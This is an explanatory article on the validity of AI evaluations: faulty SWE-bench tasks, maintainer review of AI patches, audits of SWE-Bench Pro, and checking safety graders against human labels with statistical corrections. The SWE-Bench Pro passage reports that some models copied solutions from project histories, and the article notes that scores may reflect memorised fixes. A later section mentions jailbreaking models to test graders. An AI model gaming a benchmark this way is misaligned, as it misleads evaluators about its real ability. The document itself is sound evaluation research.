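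The screening may still have caught most of the faulty tasks. It removed about 1,160 tasks and let at least 82 faulty ones through. If every removed task was faulty, it missed about 7% of the faulty tasks (82 out of 1,242). Even then, a sizeable share of the 500 remaining tasks were faulty, because so many of the original tasks had problems. The true miss rate is higher if OpenAI removed many sound tasks, as it suspected, or if the 362 unaudited tasks include more faulty ones.

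*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reused the 2024 labels but kept only the tasks on which all the original reviewers agreed completely. Two of the researchers then reviewed these tasks again, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.928. That is very high agreement, but the researchers had already discarded the tasks most likely to divide people.

### When passing is the suspicious result

A faulty task can also produce a misleading pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning includes the detail that the project may have added this setting around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned in training.

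OpenAI then tested three models from different companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for some tasks. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such knowledge, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be 83.6%, just above the best model's 80.9%. Further gains could easily come from memory, so OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro.

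### Maintainers review patches that were once good enough

Even a fair test checks only whether the code works. The people who look after a software project, its maintainers, also care whether a patch is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured that difference. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and PRs, or pull requests, are patches submitted for review.)

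Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work, and METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI. METR concluded that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests into their projects.

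METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches to find out how consistent such decisions are. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted 32 of them (about 68%).

Some of the 15 rejections may be noise, since maintainers differ in what they object to and may be stricter on some days than others. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human patches (40 of the 47) were rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 7 fell below that, so at least 8 of the 15 rejected patches were close, and a different reviewer might well have accepted them.

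Standards may also have changed. Brand and Denain note that half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier. A patch that met a project's standards in 2018 might not meet them now, in which case the original approval is out of date and the new decision is right.

The review conditions could also have contributed. Maintainers normally see results from automated tests and style checks, but these tools no longer worked on the old versions of the projects. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests, but the maintainers may still have requested changes over issues that the missing checks would have settled. On the other hand, some maintainers may have recognised a patch that their project had once merged, which would have made them more likely to accept it.

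METR attributes the result partly to subjectivity, which is plausible for the near misses. But the study can't separate noise from changed standards, because no maintainer judged the same patch twice and the two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different patches. A second review would reverse many of the 15 rejections if they came from noise, but would uphold most of them if standards had changed. Changed standards would also make rejections more common among the older patches. Restoring the tools for a random half of the patches would measure the tools' effect.

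METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same bug, and found no sign of either. The estimated change in the acceptance rate was 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for human patches. In its example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, so the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. This correction is right only if reviewers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones.

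To allow for both mistakes, let $p$ be the true share of good patches, $a$ the share of good patches that reviewers accept and $b$ the share of bad patches that they accept. As with the share of outputs that reviewers label harmful, the overall share they accept, $m$, is

$$m = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Subtracting $b$ from both sides gives $m - b = p\,(a-b)$, so

$$p=\frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to calculate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With $m$ at 34%, $a$ at 68% and $b$ at zero, it gives METR's 50%. If reviewers accept 10% of bad patches, so that $b$ is 10%, it gives 0.24/0.58, or about 41%.

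In METR's study, however, maintainers did not have the chance to accept most of the bad patches. METR counted any patch that failed the automated tests as rejected. If a share $g$ of patches passes the tests and all the good ones are among them, reviewers can wrongly accept only the remaining $g-p$, and the formula becomes

$$p=\frac{m-g\,b}{a-b}$$

If 60% of patches pass the tests, the corrected figure is 0.28/0.58, or about 48%.

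| Share of bad patches that reviewers accept | Corrected figure if they review every patch | Corrected figure if they review only the 60% that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 4% | 47% | 49% |
| 10% | 41% | 48% |
| 20% | 29% | 46% |

METR's simpler correction is less fragile than it first appears because the automated tests have already removed many of the bad patches. To measure $b$ directly, METR would have needed patches that pass the tests but have known faults, such as human patches with a bug inserted.

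The 68% is a bigger source of uncertainty. It is based on only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted score in the example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

Using 68% for $a$ also assumes that the maintainers were wrong to reject the 15 human patches. If standards had risen and all 15 rejections were correct, the 68% wouldn't measure reviewers' mistakes. If the maintainers also made no mistakes about the AI patches, 34% of those patches would be good by today's standards. The 50% is safer as a comparison because it means that maintainers accepted the model's work half as often as previously merged human work, whatever the reason for the rejections.

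The choice affects the size of METR's main result. Across the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 35 percentage points below the automated pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards.

### One in 27 and 59.4%

METR assumed that a patch which fails the automated tests is bad. To test this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR published this 15 days after OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the tasks it audited had faults, mostly tests that reject working solutions.

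Both results can be right because the reviewers checked different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected any valid patch they saw. Suppose 10 of the 27 tasks had unfair tests, but the models wrote a valid solution to only one of those 10, and the tests rejected it. OpenAI's engineers would then count 10 of the 27 tasks, and METR's maintainers would count one.

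The two groups also judged different tasks by different standards. OpenAI audited the tasks that o3 struggled with, whereas METR's patches included work by older models that often failed for ordinary reasons. OpenAI counted a solution as valid if it worked, but METR's maintainers accepted a patch only if they were willing to merge it. They rejected a third of the human patches, so they probably rejected some working AI patches too.

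Finally, METR's sample is small and not random. The patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

As models improve, unfair tests should cause a growing share of their remaining failures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two language models compare the bug report with the tests for each of the 500 tasks, and flagged a task if both models predicted that the tests would reject a reasonable fix. This flagged 117 tasks (23%), including 85% of those that none of the 30 best systems had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. This difference is a further reason not to apply OpenAI's 59.4% to the whole set.

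Applying the correction above to the 23.4% estimate lowers it only to 22.5%. The correction uses error rates from tasks where human reviewers or earlier results gave a clear answer. On those tasks, the two models together flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones, but they probably make more mistakes on borderline tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the unfair requirements and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of these will be wrong patches that a weaker test let through. When they forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks also passed. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of rejected patches that were good, but it still gives reason to doubt that METR's 3.7% holds for the strongest systems.

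### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 because models seemed to have memorised less of it, though that does not show whether its tests are fair. Scale AI developed it from larger changes to software projects, and its public part has 731 tasks. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the new test. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks that might be broken. Five engineers then reviewed each of these, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. In a parallel review, AI agents examined each task several times and a researcher made the final decision.

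| Review of the 286 tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks | Share of all 731 with tests that check too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agent-assisted review in 74% of the cases where that review assigned a type of fault. OpenAI suggests that the agents' review undercounted faults, which may be right, especially for tests that check too little. But the agents could search the project's code, which sometimes makes a detail missing from the instructions obvious. Some of the 49 extra tasks that the engineers judged broken may therefore be fair to a model that searches the code first. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

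As in February, people reviewed only tasks already under suspicion. The engineers did not check the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. The engineers may also have been more inclined to find faults if they knew every task they received had been flagged.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, four and a half months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

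### Repairing the tasks

Scale AI revised the test with another company, Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that their own audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task, deciding whether each flag was justified. Of the flagged tasks, 68 were repaired, 89 were dropped and 43 were left unchanged. More than a fifth therefore needed no change, so a count of flags is not a reliable count of faults.

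A final pass over the whole set led to 116 more edits to task instructions, nearly all in tasks that the audits had not flagged. Most of these edits added a requirement that the tests already enforced.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the total. This is more than double OpenAI's estimate of 30%, but 247 of the 480 had problems in the grading software or its setup, and another 21 fell under "miscellaneous". The other 212, or 29% of all tasks, had faulty instructions or tests. That share is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams used different categories and may not have flagged the same tasks.

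Dan and colleagues also checked their repairs without relying on another reviewer's opinion. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a patch from the edited instructions alone, and the team kept the edit only if that patch passed the hidden tests. A passing patch is strong evidence that the new instructions contain enough information to pass, but it can't show that the tests would accept every other valid solution.

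## Are old human labels still good enough to check an automated grader?

Before relying on an automated grader, a team usually runs it on a small set of outputs that people have already judged and measures how often the labels match. If they match often enough, the team uses the grader on everything else. Those human labels then determine what counts as correct for thousands of outputs that nobody will read.

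Errors in the human labels carry over to the grader chosen with them. Suppose 50 of 500 outputs are harmful, but the labels call 10 of those safe, either because reviewers made mistakes or because an older rubric allowed them. A grader that makes only those 10 errors will score higher against the labels than one that labels every output correctly. If the team chooses that grader and runs it on 10,000 similar outputs, the grader will miss about 200 harmful ones, and the team will report a harm rate of 8% instead of 10%.

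Testing more outputs doesn't correct a grader's bias. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety test sets often contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A larger test would narrow that interval, but a grader that underreports harm by two percentage points would still underreport it by the same amount.

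### Outputs unlike those used for approval

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety graders under conditions that differ from those in which developers usually validate them. It used five methods, from plain requests to automated searches, to get four open models to comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. This introduced three kinds of shift, because attacks can distort a model's text, each model has its own style, and some harms are harder to recognise than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to spot than explicit violence.

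People scored 6,642 outputs from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or above as harmful. They labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people who had passed a ten-question quiz to label the rest. When the researchers checked 90 of the hired reviewers' labels, they agreed with the reviewers 95% of the time about whether the output was harmful.

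The researchers then selected 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the graders' results were close to 50%. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench grader correctly graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

Moving the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. The researchers calculated how often a grader called JailJudge scored a harmful output higher than a harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

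These figures cover only outputs that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so they don't mean that graders are wrong about half of all outputs. People labelled only the flagged outputs to save effort, which left out most of the obvious refusals. If StrongREJECT flagged 500 of 10,000 outputs, a second grader that was right on half of those and on 99% of the rest would be about 97% accurate overall. But researchers count flagged outputs as successful attacks, so poor accuracy on them is still a serious problem. People judged only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, though the paper gives 22% as the share judged harmless.

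Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. Reviewers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A grader designed to look for usable instructions would label those instructions differently even if it worked as intended.

False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. A grader that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs would look excellent in a validation test. But if an attack makes 10,000 attempts at one request, that grader will flag about 10 of them even if all are harmless, and a researcher who counts any flag as a success will conclude that the attack worked. In the paper's main example, a method that relies on repeated attempts had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

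The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people judged harmful. It can only lower the rate, because nobody checked the unflagged outputs for missed harm. It can also lower the rate too far when a request has several flagged outputs. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one of ten is harmful is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

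Combining graders didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. One grader was right on 54% of outputs overall but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. If 5% of the 2,746 labels were wrong, about 137 outputs would be mislabelled, and these would tend to be the ones where every grader disagreed with the label.

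### When more than one label is defensible

A grader's label can also differ from the recorded one when both are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single reviewer may think two labels fit when the form allows only one.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is safe. Forty think only "safe" is a reasonable answer, 20 think only "unsafe" is, and 40 would accept either. If 30 of the people who would accept either choose "safe" when they have to pick one, "safe" wins 70 to 30. A grader that answers "unsafe" is then wrong by the majority label, even though 60 people consider "unsafe" a reasonable answer. A team that wants to block any reply that most people would accept calling unsafe would prefer that grader.

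The recorded labels don't show whether a reviewer thought both labels fit. A 70 to 30 split between "safe" and "unsafe" could mean that 70 people accepted only "safe" and 30 accepted only "unsafe", or that some accepted both and had to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that reviewers' underlying views can't be determined from single choices unless the rubric tells them what to do when several labels fit, such as choosing "maybe".

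The researchers compared ways of choosing a grader on 11 tasks, including judging toxicity and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models by agreement with people's single choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When they scored the models against all the labels people would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter matched people's 30% less well than Mistral Small's did. The published version adds a ninth model and puts the largest such loss at 31%.

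However, the researchers had only single choices from people, while the models gave both single choices and full sets of acceptable labels, so they simulated the sets for people. Their key assumption was how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, that is 30 of the 70 who chose "safe", or 43%. The researchers varied this share across the range they had measured in the models, which for one task ran from 10% to 53%. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of grader can depend on this share, but they don't show how large it is among people.

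When more than one label could fit an item, Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling reviewers how to choose or letting them select every label that fits. A team with old single-choice labels can ask people to label a small set of items both ways. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data. If that isn't possible, the researchers recommend comparing the grader with the full distribution of human labels instead of the majority label.

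### Does the grader do as well as one more reviewer?

People also disagree with the majority, so a grader's agreement score means little without a human score to compare it with. On the DICES conversations, Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.59 with the panel's average, higher than the median person's labels but lower than the average of three people's labels.

Of the 27 conversations that GPT-4 labelled safe and most of the panel labelled unsafe, 17 involved harmless-looking replies to requests for medical, legal or other personal advice. A team that used GPT-4 to label thousands of conversations would repeat this pattern throughout, while the judgements of a group of different reviewers would probably vary more.

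*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with a single reviewer into a formal test. It needs at least three reviewers and usually 50 to 100 items. The researchers leave out one reviewer at a time and check, for each item, whether that reviewer or the grader agrees more closely with the others.

For reviewer $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the grader agrees with the others at least as well as $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which $j$ agrees with them at least as well as the grader does. Ties count towards both. The grader beats reviewer $j$ if a significance test supports

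$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled reviewers and 0.2 for experts. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers after correcting for multiple tests.

Suppose that on 100 items the left-out reviewer agrees better with the others on 15, the grader does so on 10, and they tie on 75. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.90. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05. With an allowance of 0.15, the grader is two standard errors better than required (p = 0.024 before the correction), even though the reviewer did better more often. With no allowance, the grader would not win. A pass therefore means the grader is good enough for its price, but perhaps not for a safety decision.

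The basic test can also pass a useless grader when harm is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are harmful, and each of three reviewers catches 90% of harmful outputs and clears 98% of safe ones. A grader that labels everything safe would do worse than the left-out reviewer on about 4 outputs and better on about 2. That difference of 0.02 is well within even the smallest allowance, so the grader would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which safety teams should use.

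In their experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but results also varied within datasets. When assessing chatbots' emotional support for queer young people, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. A grader is less likely to pass when the reviewers disagree strongly. The researchers see some value in this, because a failure can alert a team to unclear guidelines or unsuitable reviewers.

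*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version that doesn't require the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly draws a few human labels per item, replaces one with the grader's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the grader passes only if disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by no more than 10%. This version would reject the grader that labels everything safe, because disagreement would rise from about 0.39 to 0.71.

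With the default instructions, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of several sets of instructions for each combination, 47% passed, though some of the increase may be luck, since each grader had several chances. About 100 items were often enough.

Both tests measure a grader against the reviewers' shared view, so if the labels come from an older rubric, it passes by matching that rubric.

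### Correcting a rate with 500 human labels

A team can also use an imperfect grader and correct its result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines many machine labels with a few human ones to calculate a confidence interval without assuming anything about how good the grader is.

Let $f(X)$ be 1 if the grader marks output $X$ unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the human label on the same scale. With $N$ outputs that only the grader has labelled and $n$ that people have labelled too, the estimate, as *PERRY* (2025) writes it out, is

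$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)$$

The first term is the grader's rate on the large set, and the second is the human rate minus the grader's rate on the small set. Suppose the grader marks 12.0% of 10,000 outputs unsafe. On 500 outputs that people also judged, the grader marks 12.4% unsafe and people mark 9.4%. The difference is −3.0 points, so the corrected rate is 12.0 − 3.0 = 9.0%.

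The margin of error depends on how often the grader and the people disagree about individual outputs, which the two percentages don't show. Of the 500 outputs, the grader marked 62 unsafe and people marked 47, but the two sets could overlap a lot or very little.

| Overlap in the 500 | Both unsafe | Only the grader | Only people | Margin, human labels alone | Margin, corrected rate | Margin, weighted correction |
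|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 22 | 7 | 2.6 points | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Small | 10 | 52 | 37 | 2.6 points | 3.7 points | 2.5 points |

With a large overlap, the grader's labels are worth about 180 extra human ones. With a small overlap, the team would do better to ignore the grader. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing a weight $\lambda$ for the grader's contribution. Here the estimate is 9.4 + $\lambda$(12.0 − 12.4), which gives 9.0% when $\lambda$ is 1 and 9.4% when it is 0. The last column uses the weight that gives the smallest margin, about 0.6 for the large overlap and 0.07 for the small one.

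### Why old labels can break the correction

The correction works if the 500 outputs are a random sample of the outputs the team wants to measure, judged under the rubric it wants to apply. If they come from an older model, the −3.0 points reflect the grader's errors on that model's outputs. A new model might refuse more clearly, which would reduce false alarms, but cause harm in subtler ways that the grader misses.

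Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of the new model's outputs and misses harm in another 6%. It still marks 12.0% unsafe, but the true rate is 12.0 − 2.0 + 6.0 = 16.0%. For an older rubric, suppose people would mark 14.0% of the same 500 outputs unsafe under the new one. The right correction is then 14.0 − 12.4 = +1.6 points.

| Source of the 500 labels | Correction applied | Correction needed | Corrected rate | True rate |
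|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model and rubric | −3.0 | −3.0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Older model | −3.0 | +4.0 | 9.0% | 16.0% |
| Older rubric | −3.0 | +1.6 | 9.0% | 13.6% |

In the second and third rows, the corrected rate is further from the true rate than the grader's uncorrected 12.0%. The calculated margin is still 2.2 points because it covers only random error. In the third row, 9.0% is a sound estimate of the rate under the old rubric, so the team could still publish it labelled as such.

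The correction can fail even if the grader's error rates stay the same. In the case with a large overlap, the grader catches 85% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 5% of safe ones. If it marks 30% of a more dangerous model's outputs unsafe, subtracting 3 points gives 27%. But those error rates imply a true rate of about 31%, because the model produces more harmful outputs for the grader to miss and fewer safe ones to flag wrongly.

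### Which outputs need fresh labels

Whether the team needs fresh labels depends on what has changed since it collected the old ones.

| Change | Use of the old labels | Fresh labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| New grader, same model and rubric | Test the new grader on them | None, unless the team used the old labels to tune it |
| New model | Check that the grader still handles old cases | A random sample of the new model's outputs |
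| New rubric | Estimate the rate under the old rubric | The old outputs, judged again, if the model is the same |
| New kinds of request or attack | Check the familiar kinds | A sample of each new kind |

Fresh human labels are worth collecting even when the grader's flag rate is stable. In the older-model example, the grader flagged 12.4% of the old outputs and 12.0% of the new ones, although its errors had changed completely. A fresh sample of 100 would measure the gap between people and the grader with a standard error of about 3 points. That would probably reveal the example's seven-point change, but not a two-point change.

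As in the re-review of old labels, the team should draw the fresh sample at random from both the outputs that the grader flagged and those it passed. The SWE-Bench Pro audit left out the passed outputs. The sample should also include outputs on which several graders agree, because the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were often wrong together.

The team should send about 100 of the outputs to at least three reviewers each, so that it can compare the grader with a single person. Those reviewers can also mark every label they would accept for each output. The team should hide some of the new labels from anyone who adjusts the grader, or the grader's score will show how well they fitted it to those labels.

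A team that only wants to rank systems may need fewer fresh labels. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, tested three small language models on hate speech. Cohen's kappa between each model and the human majority was at most 0.34, yet the models' labels ranked hate-speech detectors in much the same order as human labels did. This works only if the grader's errors affect all the systems similarly, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the errors varied with the model being graded. A team ranking chatbots by safety should therefore collect some fresh labels for every chatbot, including those the grader rates safest.
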